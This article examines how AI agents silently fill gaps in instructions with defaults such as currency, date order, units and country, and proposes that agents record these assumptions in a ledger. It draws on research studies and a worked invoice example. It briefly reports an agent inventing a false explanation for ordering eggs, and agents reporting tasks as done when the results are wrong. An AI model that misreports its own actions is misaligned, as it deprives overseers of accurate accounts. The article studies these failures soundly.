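# Making AI agents record the defaults they assume

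## Silent defaults and the proposal to record them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a payment system, a calendar or a code editor. To pay a bill, for example, an agent opens the bill, finds the payee, fills in the bank's form and submits it. People usually assign such tasks in a sentence or two, which rarely contains everything the agent needs. If nobody has specified a currency, the agent still has to enter one in the bank's form. A default is the value an agent uses when nobody has supplied one. Most defaults are harmless, but some are expensive, and the person who gave the instruction often can't tell which ones the agent used. One proposed remedy is to have the agent record each default it uses.

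### Why instructions leave gaps

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes agents that manage software as working in a loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step, and the loop continues until the turn is over. Any of these actions can have real effects, so the products offer approval settings that range from confirming every action to confirming none. The trend is toward fewer confirmations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as pursuing goals, often set in natural language, with much less human help than before, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of agents.

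The problem starts with natural language, because speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to fill in. This works well enough between people. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to buy a gallon of milk. The person who gets the request can ask what kind, someone who buys the milk every week already knows, and someone who knows the household may remember that it likes organic. An agent has that shared history only to the extent that somebody has connected it to old emails and past payments, yet people tend to instruct it as they would a colleague.

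A gap is a value or choice that the task needs but the instruction does not give. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers using deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They picked out the conversations in which the researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of the 203 cases, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. For 45% of those 176, the missing information included scope, such as a time period, a place or a population. This suggests that people often discover what they left out by looking at a result, which is a problem when the result is an action such as a bank transfer. The figures are not an estimate of how many instructions have gaps, since people who reword a query have usually found something wrong with it.

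### One invoice, twelve payments

Suppose a buyer in London tells an agent to "pay the Toronto supplier's invoice for 1,500 by 5 pm on 05/04/2027". This instruction has at least three gaps, although it looks complete and a colleague who had paid this supplier before might not question it.

The amount has no currency. It could be in pounds, because the buyer is in London; Canadian dollars, because the supplier is in Toronto; or US dollars, because some Canadian firms bill foreign customers in them. If the invoice is in Canadian dollars, then at illustrative exchange rates of 1.80 Canadian dollars to the pound and 1.40 to the US dollar, an agent that sends £1,500 pays the equivalent of 2,700 Canadian dollars, which is 1,200 too many. An agent that sends 1,500 US dollars pays the equivalent of 2,100. If the invoice is for £1,500 and the agent sends 1,500 Canadian dollars, more than two-fifths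 of the bill remains unpaid.

The date 05/04/2027 is also ambiguous. It means 5 April in Britain and 4 May in the United States, and Canadians use both orders. The buyer's own habits suggest April, but if the buyer copied the date from the supplier's paperwork, it may well mean May. An agent that schedules the payment for 4 May when the supplier expected it on 5 April pays 29 days late.

The hour is also ambiguous, though the possible error is smaller. Both cities are on summer time on either date, so 5 pm in London is noon in Toronto. If the buyer meant London time and the agent uses Toronto time, the agent can pay as late as 10 pm in London, five hours after the deadline, and it will still report that it paid on time.

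With three possible currencies, two possible dates and two possible clocks, one short sentence has twelve readings. For each of them, the form validates, the account has the funds, the bank sends a confirmation and the agent marks the task as done. At most one reading is what the buyer meant, and the confirmation doesn't show whether the agent picked it.

The three gaps carry different levels of risk. An agent that pays before noon in Toronto on 5 April meets the deadline under every reading of the date and the hour, and at worst pays a month early. It can't hedge the same way on currency, because no single payment is right in all three currencies. A default is material when another permissible value would change the result in a way the user cares about. The currency is material whatever the agent does. The date order is material if the agent waits for the deadline, but perhaps not if it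 pays at once.

Wrong currencies were a problem in business payments before AI agents. Trustmi, which sells payment-error detection, analyzed $240 billion of business payments over one year and reported catching $5 billion in errors before the money left. Currency mismatches accounted for 20% of that, or about $1 billion (Bacudo, 2026, *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*). These are a vendor's figures about its own product and are not about AI agents, but they suggest that a wrong currency can get far through an ordinary payment process before anyone stops it.

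### Four things an agent can do with a gap

The agent can look up the currency, which is probably on the invoice and may also be on the purchase order or the record of the last payment. A value found this way is not a default, because somebody supplied it. But a lookup may only narrow the options. For example, "$1,500" on an invoice rules out pounds but leaves two kinds of dollar.

An agent can fill a gap in its instructions by asking the user a clarifying question before it acts. A question about the currency takes a few seconds to settle if the buyer is at a desk, but it holds up the payment if the buyer is on a plane. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising web-browsing agents, participants liked getting clarifying questions during a task. But the researchers expected that asking about every decision, even whether a source is trustworthy,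 would overburden users, and they wanted another way to make users aware of assumptions that did not merit an interruption.

An AI agent can assume a value and carry on without telling anyone. This is a silent default, and complaints about it are common. The blogger atmoio, in *There is no skill in AI coding*, quotes a January 2026 post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose most common complaint about coding models was that they "make wrong assumptions on your behalf" and proceed without checking. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested also tended to fill in missing information from what they had learned in training, and often went ahead without asking even when they had recognized that something was missing.

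The agent can also assume a value, carry on, and record that it did. For the invoice, the record might read: "Currency not given. Used Canadian dollars because the supplier is in Toronto." A ledger is a structured record of the defaults an agent assumed during a task, with one entry for each default. It is visible to the overseer, the person responsible for checking the agent's work, who is often the user and in this case is the buyer.

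A ledger lets the buyer find the agent's guess without reconstructing the whole transaction. If the entry arrives before the money goes, the buyer can stop the payment. An entry that arrives afterwards can still help the buyer get the money back, but that is much weaker protection. Recording the guess does not improve it, so an agent that writes the entry sends the same 1,500 Canadian dollars as one that does not.

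Models already differ in how they handle missing information. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, and had another model label the behavior. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models more often filled in missing information without asking or mentioning it. The paper's example of the harm is a travel plan that assumes the user has a car. A user who relies on public transport may book the accommodation before noticing the assumption. The better models in this study mentioned their assumptions as they worked, which shows that some current models already disclose them. This is still some way short of a ledger, which has to list the assumptions in a form somebody can check.

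### Where the idea came from

Programs that keep track of their own assumptions are older than language models. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), which tests agents that turn an engineer's written brief into a specification for design software, connects the idea to assumption-based truth maintenance, a technique from the 1980s. A reasoning program using this technique stores each conclusion with the assumptions it rests on. When an assumption turns out to be false, the program can find every conclusion that depended on it. Those programs worked with statements that were already labeled as assumptions. With a language model, producing the labels is the hard part, because a model that enters "CAD" as the currency on a payment form doesn't mark it as an assumption.

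The security researcher Joseph Thacker gave an early, plain statement of the proposal for language-model agents in two blog posts published a day apart in May 2024. Both use the example of a user asking an assistant to "Make us dinner reservations at Malone's next Friday", which doesn't specify the branch, the time, or whether children are coming. In *Unveiling AI's Hidden Assumptions*, Thacker suggested that the assistant return a second field, "assumptions_made", with its reply. In his sample output, the reply confirms a table for two adults at the downtown branch at 7:30 pm, and the field lists three assumptions with a reason for each: no children, because of how the user phrased the request; downtown, because it is closest to home; and 7:30, because that is a typical time for dinner.

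The sample also leaves out an assumption. "Next Friday" can mean the coming Friday or the one after it, and the imaginary assistant repeats the phrase in its confirmation without specifying in the field which one it means. The omission is minor in a blog post, but it suggests that the method can miss assumptions, since even someone inventing an example to display hidden assumptions overlooked one.

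Thacker's follow-up, *assumptions_made*, put more emphasis on agents that work with other agents. If agent B returns its assumptions along with its answer, agent A can correct a wrong one or check with the user before building on it. Otherwise, small errors could compound. Thacker also thought that people would tolerate different amounts of assuming, and that developers could study the collected lists for patterns. The posts report no tests of these ideas, but they include a sentence that readers could paste into ChatGPT's memory to try the approach themselves.

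Later that year Stoica and colleagues reached a similar idea from software engineering, where written specifications of what a program should do are a basic tool. Their example is the question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" The user wants to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but gets the flight time from Italy to France. The paper offers two simple fixes. The system can ask which cities and means of transport the user has in mind, or it can state its assumptions in the answer: the *flying* time between Venice, *Italy*, and Paris, *France*, is 1 hour 50 minutes. The user can then see at once what to correct. The paper adds that models might need further training to do this. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) applies the second option, stating assumptions, to computer code.

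In the Venice question, a wrong flight time is harmless until the user acts on it, and the assumptions are in the same sentence as the answer. With the Toronto invoice, the agent acts itself, and its assumptions may be twenty steps back in a form field the user never sees, so they need to be recorded separately. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that does this. Before deriving anything, its main solver must enter its reading of the problem, its definitions and its conventions in a ledger, and later steps must cite the entries they rely on. This is close to the full proposal, although a physicist checking a derivation has more patience and time than a buyer checking a payment.

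### The eggs

In November 2026 Matt Smith, an investor, received 72 eggs after his AI agent filled his shopping cart. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports the exchange that followed, from a screenshot Smith posted. The agent confirmed that it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart Smith checked out. When Smith asked why, it replied, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4," and suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent conceded that it had added them for no reason.

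Smith called the error with the eggs a hallucination, which seems right. It does not really fit under silent defaults, because a default fills a gap in the instructions and the list did not include eggs. A clearer example would be the agent that bought 2 kilograms of garlic, about 40 heads, for a shopper who wanted 2 heads. Winstand retells that story from a Reddit thread in *My favorite OpenClaw thread this week was the guy who accidentally bought*, a post that also advertises a model-hosting service. It is not clear whether the shopper's list gave the unit. If it said only "garlic, 2", the agent filled in kilograms as a default.

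The agent had not recorded its reason for adding the eggs, so when asked afterwards, it produced a plausible but false explanation. Smith could refute it only because the list was short and he had written it. An entry made when the eggs went into the cart would at least not have been a reconstruction, and Smith could have noticed it before he paid.

The agent may not have made such an entry, since nothing in the exchange suggests that it registered the eggs as a choice. The description of *Solver Agent* identifies the same weakness in a system designed around its ledger: the agent may fail to recognize that it made a choice, and nobody can examine an assumption that is not written down. The proposal therefore depends on several uncertain conditions. The agent has to know when it has assumed something and say so, even when the admission makes its work look less finished. The buyer in London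 has to read the entry about Canadian dollars rather than approve it unread along with nine others. And if the ledger lists no assumption about the currency, the buyer has to be able to trust that the agent made none.

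## How language models choose a currency, unit or country when none is given

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the surrounding software picks one of the more likely ones. When an agent reaches the currency field of a payment form, "GBP", "CAD" and "USD" each have some probability, and one of them goes into the field. The process is the same whether or not the user named a currency, so a guessed value isn't labeled as a guess.

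The probability a model gives each currency, unit or country comes first from its training text. If dollar amounts usually followed similar wording in that text, the model is likely to continue with dollars. Developers then shift these probabilities when they turn the raw model into an assistant by tuning it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Details in the prompt shift them too, such as its language, a city name or a table already in kilograms.

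Researchers have tested some parts of this usual account far better than others. It is fairly easy to count which defaults a model produces, but harder to find out why, because outsiders rarely have the training text.

### Dollars, kilograms and miles

In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families for figures without saying which unit to use. The questions, all in English, covered GDP per person in 148 countries, food prices by weight, and distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China, Japan and the United States.

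The models gave GDP in US dollars about 80% of the time on average, and in the country's own currency 17% of the time. For food prices, they always used kilograms for countries that use kilograms and pounds for the United States. They always gave distances in kilometers for the four metric countries, but used miles for American cities only 73% of the time.

So these models have no single American default. Their choice seems to depend on the kind of fact. GDP figures usually come in dollars, while most of the world buys rice by the kilo. Bui and colleagues conclude that models tend to copy the most common convention in the data. If that is right, the 80% may not carry over to payments, since suppliers have no particular reason to invoice in dollars.

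In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models pictures of items, such as a chair, and asked what each one cost. With no earlier conversation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always answered in dollars, and the other models did much the same. The models mostly used metric units for temperatures, distances, speeds and room sizes.

Models also reasoned in dollars when the question specified another currency. Bui and colleagues had models work out GDP in other currencies step by step, and in 91% of cases they started from US dollars and converted. When the larger models had to answer without those steps, their accuracy score was 72% lower than for dollars.

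### The language of the question

A missing country matters even more when the question is about rules. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) uses 60 prompts on matters such as tax, labor protection and pensions. Wang and Suresh took topics from legal datasets and international agreements, removed every country, statute, agency and local term, and reduced each one to a short phrase such as "Legal protections against discrimination". A bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Chinese.

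Four models built in the United States and three built in China answered every question under three conditions. The first had no system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The second had a system prompt that asked for a helpful, concise answer, and the third had one that demanded a single answer. An annotator then labeled all 2,520 responses by the country whose rules they assumed. The table gives the results for the two conditions that differed most.

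| Models built in | Prompt language | US rules, no system prompt | US rules, single answer | Chinese rules, no system prompt | Chinese rules, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 29.2% | 69.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| United States | Chinese | 0.8% | 0.0% | 42.9% | 58.8% |
| China | English | 16.1% | 81.1% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| China | Chinese | 1.1% | 5.6% | 61.7% | 46.1% |

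The prompt's language was a much better predictor of which country's rules a model assumed than the model's origin was. In all seven models, prompts in Chinese made Chinese rules more likely, and prompts in English made US rules more likely. Language is a poor guide to where people live, though. A Chinese speaker in Toronto, for example, needs Canadian rules.

With no system prompt, many answers avoided the choice. When the US-built models got an English prompt, 35% of their answers compared several countries and another 35% stayed general. The demand for a single answer nearly abolished the comparisons, which fell below 1%, although it contained no information about where the user was. Pooled over all seven models, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts then used US rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese ones. (Most of the remaining answers in Chinese were still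 general.)

This matters for agents because the currency field in a payment form also requires a single answer. Wang and Suresh tested chat answers, not forms, but their result suggests that a model that hedges sensibly in conversation may stop hedging when it has to fill in a field.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as the national currency, "my time zone" and the common date format. It used 12 languages covering 49 countries and regions. In the 11 languages other than English, the models offered the US answer as a valid one 50% of the time. Coincidence would explain 26%, because the local and US answers are sometimes the same (Indonesia and the United States both have a drinking age of 21, for instance). The excess of 24 points varied by model, from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for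 Grok 4. It was largest, at 30 points on average, in the group of questions that includes currency and time zone.

The 50% overstates the danger for an agent, because it includes the 17.5% of responses that listed the US answer next to a correct local one. In 6.5% of responses the US answer replaced the local one, and in another 8.7% the model chose a local answer that happened to match the American one, such as 911 as the emergency number for a question in Spanish. An agent with one field to fill can keep only one item from a list of answers, and Mor-Lan and colleagues did not test which one it would keep.

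In a comparison of places that share a language, those with larger populations got more attention, but with diminishing returns. A place with about ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher on a scale where 1 is a fair share. Among English-speaking countries, the United States was over-represented, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were under-represented.

### Where the defaults come from

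Researchers have mostly explained the origin of these defaults with hypotheses that fit their results but that they haven't tested. Wang and Suresh suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" often appear near American agencies and statutes in web text, and that Chinese legal terms appear near Chinese ones. They add that the people who rate answers during later training may favor American framing. They say their audit can't separate these causes from each other, from differences in the translated wording, or from hidden instructions that a vendor adds for particular regions.

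Miao and colleagues searched large web collections and found 113 million occurrences of "USD", about twice as many as for all the other currencies in their test combined. This fits the models' default to dollars. But they also found imperial units of speed more often than metric ones, by roughly 70% to 30%, and the models still leaned metric, so word frequency alone can't explain their defaults. The search covered public text collections, which may differ from the training data each developer used.

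Researchers have measured the effect of later training most directly. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared raw models with their tuned versions, using the same worked examples in the prompts. In every model family, the tuned version gave the US answer more often. The tuned models' answers were also spread more evenly among countries that share a language. The proposed explanation is that training for helpfulness teaches models to list more options, and the United States tends to be one of the additions. Tuning did increase the number of answers per question, and this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the rise in US answers. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it or show which feature of the tuning was responsible.

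All the models in these studies are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, but better models may not lose these defaults. In the comparison of raw and tuned models, the larger ones leaned more heavily toward US answers. Larger models did better in the experiments by Miao and colleagues, but mainly when the prompt told them to think about where the user came from.

### Identifying the country without using it

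Miao and colleagues tested whether models pick the wrong unit because they can't tell where the user is. They used short conversations containing clues to one of ten countries, such as a French phone number or a mention of the French retailer Fnac. Each conversation ended with a question about a picture, such as "What is the temperature?" One task was to name the user's country. The other was to answer the question with a number and a unit, following an instruction to suit the user's preferences and cultural background.

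The models almost never named the country correctly without a clue, but did so about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. They chose the right unit 30–60% of the time at the start, since a guess is often right by luck, and improved much more slowly as clues were added. People who had lived in the countries chose the right unit 91% of the time from the same kind of conversation, so the clues were clear enough.

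The models improved sharply when the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering. The best reasoning model in each family then chose the unit at least as accurately as it identified the country. The models could therefore extract the relevant information, but they often failed to apply it in an ordinary answer. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a similar gap for social norms. Models favored Anglophone norms by 22 to 26 points when they wrote freely, but the difference was between −1 and 11 points when they picked from a list of options, so they often recognized a norm they did not produce unprompted.

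Miao and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that the user's country had played a part. Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller models, failed to connect any clue with a country in about 64% of cases when it reasoned in its usual way, and in about 22% when given the explicit instruction. These figures are rough because the search relied on fixed word patterns. An overseer reading the reasoning would often see a unit attached to a number but no statement about the country to disagree with.

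A model can warn about one ambiguity and miss a more important one. *Kanana* (2025), a report on a family of bilingual models, includes a sample answer in which a model converts dates to a standard format. The model reads 01/02/2022 as month first and 02-01-22 as day first, so both become 2 January. The surrounding dates make both readings reasonable. The answer notes that the two-digit years are ambiguous but doesn't mention that the day and month could be the other way round. This is only one example, but a ledger entry could go wrong in the same way.

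### Why an acknowledged default can pass

Most of these tests count a US answer the same way whether or not the model labels it as American. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases. It puts real questions from chatbot users to three commercial models and uses another model to judge the answers. To score US bias, the judge first looks for a sign of the country in the question, such as a place name or a program like Medicare or the NHS. If there is none, it looks for American defaults in the answer, such as naming the IRS or the FDA as the authority or treating a dollar amount as a universal norm. An answer with such a default fails unless it "explicitly and prominently acknowledges" that the information is specific to the United States or prompts the user to check local rules.

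The exemption makes sense because the failure is presenting American rules as if they applied everywhere. A reader in Manila who is told that "deposits are insured up to $250,000" may rely on that figure. If the sentence begins "In the United States", the reader knows to look up the local limit. The model's default is the same either way, but stating it lets the reader correct for it, which is also the reason for keeping a ledger.

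Without web search, GPT-5.4 failed on 3–5% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 10% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on about 14%. With search, Claude's rate roughly doubled and GPT-5.4's also rose, while Gemini's fell to a little over 9%. A default doesn't count as a failure if the model acknowledges it, so these rates are closer than the other rates to a count of unacknowledged defaults. A low rate could mean that a model seldom assumes the United States, or that it often does and says so.

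The rates are also less reliable than they look, because even a careful reader with written rules evidently finds it hard to decide whether an answer has silently assumed a country. When two people applied the criterion to a sample of answers, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.40 after they discussed their differences. This was the lowest agreement on any of the criteria for which the paper reports it.

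### Predicting the defaults on the invoice

Readers of these studies can predict a good deal about an agent's defaults before it starts work. The agent itself may never compare the options, so an instruction to "record every assumption you make" may miss some of them. A developer who knows that currency, date order and country are common trouble spots can list them and have the agent record its choice for each. The results from Miao and colleagues give some reason to think this would help, since the models they tested chose better units when the prompt made considering the user's background a separate step.

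The studies suggest that the agent is more likely to enter US dollars for the Toronto supplier's invoice than the buyer in London might expect, because models lean toward US dollars when a price has no currency. The mentions of London and Toronto should make this less likely, if the agent uses them. None of the experiments gave a model a payment form, so we can't estimate the odds from them. The ten countries in the picture test also didn't include Canada, and a model that leans toward "dollars" could still enter either US or Canadian dollars.

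There is less evidence on how models read the date. Tests of how well models handle dates don't necessarily show whether they assume the day or the month comes first. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that accepts any valid reading of an ambiguous date as correct. An agent that has identified the buyer as British from an address or a phone number is more likely to read 05/04/2027 as 5 April, but it may still schedule the payment for May.

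## How a wrong default passes through a task unnoticed

Suppose the supplier's invoice is in Canadian dollars, but the agent in London never opens it and pays 1,500 US dollars. The agent puts its default for the missing currency into a tool call, a structured request to other software. The call is valid because "USD" is a real currency code. The bank returns a plausible confirmation for US$1,500. The agent then relies on it to mark the invoice as paid, enter the cost in the accounts and store US dollars as the supplier's currency.

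The stored currency may cause the most lasting damage. Next month, an agent with a similarly vague instruction may sensibly look up the last payment. It will find "USD" in the record, and the earlier guess will look like a fact that somebody supplied.

Agents seem to get values wrong more often than they choose the wrong operation. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gave nine models 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A judge model reviewed 3,955 of the runs and found errors in the values of a call in 43.3% of them, and a wrong choice of operation in 10.3%. The 43.3% includes missing and malformed values, which software often rejects, and some errors that agents corrected before finishing, so it is not a rate of silent defaults.

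### Why the checks pass

A type check confirms that a value has the right form, such as a recognized currency code or a real date, so all twelve readings of the invoice would pass.

In one problem from *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026), a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long, and the model has to give the total length in meters. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 centimeters, but answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. The program that read the answers accepted this one because it had a number and a permitted unit, and only a comparison with the known answer exposed the error. The same program rejected correct answers written in the style of 1.494 × 10⁴ because it couldn't read them. On problems with scientific notation, Mistral's score rose from 0.5% to 99.6% after Atta-Duncan converted its answers to a form the program could read.

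A test can catch more than a type check because it compares the result with an expected one. Pysklo and colleagues compare the data in each application before and after a task, and fail the agent for any change the task's author did not expect. This would catch a payment in the wrong currency if the task's author had specified the right one. But nobody has specified the expected result for the Toronto invoice. If the agent writes its own test from the same instruction, it may put the same default in the test.

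Running the task several times and comparing the results doesn't solve this either. Atta-Duncan had models answer 120 problems in three equivalent versions each, with the numbers or units rewritten. Out of 1,200 such sets, 122 contained a disagreement, and only one of those disagreements pointed to a real error, though errors were rare on these problems. Comparing results also misses a wrong default when the model makes the same choice every time, such as always picking the same currency.

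### Three failures that look alike

The buyer can pay the wrong amount even if the agent assumed the right currency. Suppose the buyer's account is in pounds, so somebody has to convert the 1,500 Canadian dollars. At the exchange rates used earlier, the correct payment is £833.

| Failure | What happens | Amount sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong default | The agent assumes US dollars and converts them correctly | £1,167 |
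| Correct assumption, wrong conversion | The agent assumes Canadian dollars but multiplies by the exchange rate, 1.80, instead of dividing | £2,700 |
| Misplaced conversion, done twice | The agent converts to pounds, then the payment tool treats the figure as Canadian dollars and converts it again | £463 |
| Misplaced conversion, never done | The agent leaves the conversion to the tool, and the tool treats 1,500 as pounds | £1,500 |

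A misplaced conversion happens when two components each leave the conversion to the other, or when both do it. The buyer can't distinguish this from a wrong default or an arithmetic mistake by looking at the bank statement alone.

A ledger entry that reads "Currency not given, assumed US dollars" exposes the wrong default. If the error is a mistake in arithmetic or a misplaced conversion, the entry would read "assumed Canadian dollars", which is true, and a buyer who checked it might approve a wrong payment with more confidence than before. Somebody has to check the calculation to catch the arithmetic mistake, and the people who build the system have to decide which component converts the currency to prevent the misplaced conversion.

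### A square root taken twice, or not at all

*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a misplaced conversion in detail. Physicists searching for dark matter publish limits on how strongly it could interact with ordinary matter. A public repository holds more than 600 of these limits, and a single volunteer does most of the upkeep. The work is slow because papers usually give a limit as a curve on a graph, and the vertical axis can show the strength of the interaction, its square, or one of several related quantities. All the limits in the repository must be in one standard form.

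The researchers built a pipeline in which a language model reads the curve, and then a registry, a fixed set of conversion formulas in code, puts the values in standard form. One paper plotted the square of the interaction strength, so exactly one of the two had to take the square root. At that stage, the model was free to do some of the converting itself, so sometimes both took the root and sometimes neither did. As a result, otherwise correct readings were wrong by about eight powers of ten.

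For example, if the true strength is 10⁻⁸, the graph shows 10⁻¹⁶. Taking one square root gives the right answer. With no square root, the repository receives 10⁻¹⁶, which is 100 million times too small. With two, it receives 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times too large. Both wrong values are valid numbers, so the error can go unnoticed.

Two checks fixed the problem. Under one rule, only the registry converts values, and the model must return them exactly as plotted and name the quantity they represent. The reading of that paper then came within about 10% of the repository's own curve.

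The rule alone wasn't enough, because the model could still convert the values and label them as squares. So each formula in the registry also checks whether the numbers are plausible for the quantity the model named. Squares of very small numbers are much smaller still, so if the model declares squared values but the numbers fall in the unsquared range, the pipeline disregards the label and takes no root. In one case this prevented an error of six orders of magnitude. Three papers triggered the check. Two ended up close to the reference curve, and the third still had a large error from the reading itself.

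The plausibility check works because a square and its root are so far apart here. It would help little with the invoice, since 1,500 is an ordinary amount in pounds, Canadian dollars and US dollars. The rule about who converts applies better to the invoice, and it also requires the model to attach a description to each value, so that later steps don't have to infer the meaning from the number.

The pipeline has two other safeguards against silent defaults. When the registry has no approved formula for a quantity, the pipeline sends the paper to a person, as it did with 20 of the 329 papers in the test. When the model service is down, the pipeline stops instead of filling in a default answer, which would look like a finding about the paper.

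Another way to avoid a misplaced conversion is to let one component do everything. Yuan and Ramanathan also tested an agent that reads the graph and converts the values itself, without the pipeline's rules. With the same model, Claude Fable 5, 52.6% of the agent's curves met the researchers' standard for accuracy and coverage, compared with 20.9% of the pipeline's. The agent was also better at reading graphs, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a single converter. The scoring can also miss a wrong conversion factor, because it converts the extracted and reference curves to the same form before comparing them, and the error cancels out if both go through the same wrong factor.

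### The Mars Climate Orbiter

People make this mistake too. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, and the Mishap Investigation Board's *Phase I Report* gave the cause that November. Each time the spacecraft fired its small thrusters to control its rotation, the firing also nudged it slightly off course. The contractor's ground software calculated each nudge in pound-force seconds and wrote it to a file, but the navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' model understated every nudge by that factor. The board estimated that the orbiter passed about 57 kilometers above Mars instead of the planned 226.

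The specification for the file required metric units. The contractor's program didn't follow it, the navigation program depended on it being followed, and neither program converted the units. Because the specification left no gap to fill, this was not a silent default in the strict sense.

The board's account also shows how errors in a file's format can draw attention away from errors in what its numbers mean. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files, partly because of formatting errors, which engineers then corrected. Within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, the navigators noticed that the figures seemed to understate the effect of the thrusters. The error was a factor of 4.45, which was enough to lose the spacecraft but could still be mistaken for the result of an imperfect model. The navigators raised their concerns informally, and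 nobody found the cause before the spacecraft reached Mars.

### Unit errors in language models

Agents that write engineering code make similar mistakes. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (Del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a spaceflight competition problem in which they had to plan a fleet of ships to mine asteroids. The researchers read more than 600 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro to repair its own programs and found that inconsistent units and coordinate systems were the most serious and widespread source of error. The programs mixed kilometers with meters and days with seconds. They often combined units from the task with a software library's default units without converting.

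In one example, the program passed distances in astronomical units to a routine that expected kilometers, and the routine failed to find a path between two points in space. The model attributed the failure to a narrow launch window rather than to the units, and repeatedly widened the window. The researchers added a warning about units to the agent's instructions, but no attempt in the study produced a valid mission.

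This mostly shows poor skill, because the task specified its units and the agent could have looked up the library's. But a library default behaves much like a silent default. It takes effect when the program doesn't name a unit, and nothing in the call shows which unit applies. An agent that records only its own choices would probably leave out the library's default.

Once a solution contains a change of unit, a model may carry it through to the end. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school math problems and asked them to finish. In one version the steps switched units partway but kept the quantity the same, so that 240 minutes became 14,400 seconds. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%, though only the drops for Ministral 3B (33 points) and GPT-4o-mini (20 points) were statistically significant. Wrong arithmetic in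 the opening steps lowered accuracy more on average, but models often detected it and recalculated, whereas unit errors "frequently cascade silently".

That result mixes poor skill with an unstated assumption. If the question asks for hours and the model answers in seconds, the model has made a mistake. But many of the questions were like "How long will it take?", with no unit given. A model could answer such a question correctly in seconds and be marked wrong because the answer key was in minutes, a unit the test's writers assumed but didn't state.

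The errors Atta-Duncan found were purely failures of skill. Every question named the unit for the answer, so there was no default to assume, and a ledger would not have helped. Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% of the problems right in their original units, but only 69.9% when the same quantities appeared in smaller units, such as centimeters for meters. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The other four systems scored at least 97% on the converted problems, so this was one model's weakness. It was concentrated in two of the four types of problem.

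### Clocks that skip and repeat

An agent can also choose the right time zone and still get the time wrong. London is usually five hours ahead of Toronto, but the difference will be four hours from 14 to 28 March 2027 because, under the current rules, Toronto will put its clocks forward two weeks before London. An agent that correctly assumed that a 5 pm deadline in that period was in Toronto time, but added the usual five hours, would schedule the payment for 10 pm in London, an hour late.

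*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests seven models on calculations of this kind. The title refers to the night when clocks go forward, when one minute after 1:59 am is 3:00 am. The paper identifies five common types of error:

- rounding or misapplying offsets that are not whole hours, such as Kathmandu's 5 hours 45 minutes
- choosing the wrong occurrence of an hour that happens twice when clocks go back
- getting the date wrong across the international date line
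- miscounting business days
- assigning a date near New Year to the wrong numbered week or year

On 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%, and a fifth model failed to produce usable answers without further instructions. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

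Validly formatted answers were again often wrong. When the instructions restated the required format and the rules for handling time, Gemma-2-9B put every answer in a valid format but got only 30.2% right. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, the same change raised the share of Phi-4's answers in a valid format from 74.6% to 97.8%, but the share that were correct fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

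These scores mostly reflect skill, because the questions generally supplied the time zone and the rule for handling an hour that the clocks repeat or skip. For example, a question might specify the second occurrence of 1:30 am. Without that instruction, choosing either occurrence would be a default. The test also lets a model return both possible times, or abstain when no valid time exists, but a payment form usually allows neither.

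### Research questions with the details removed

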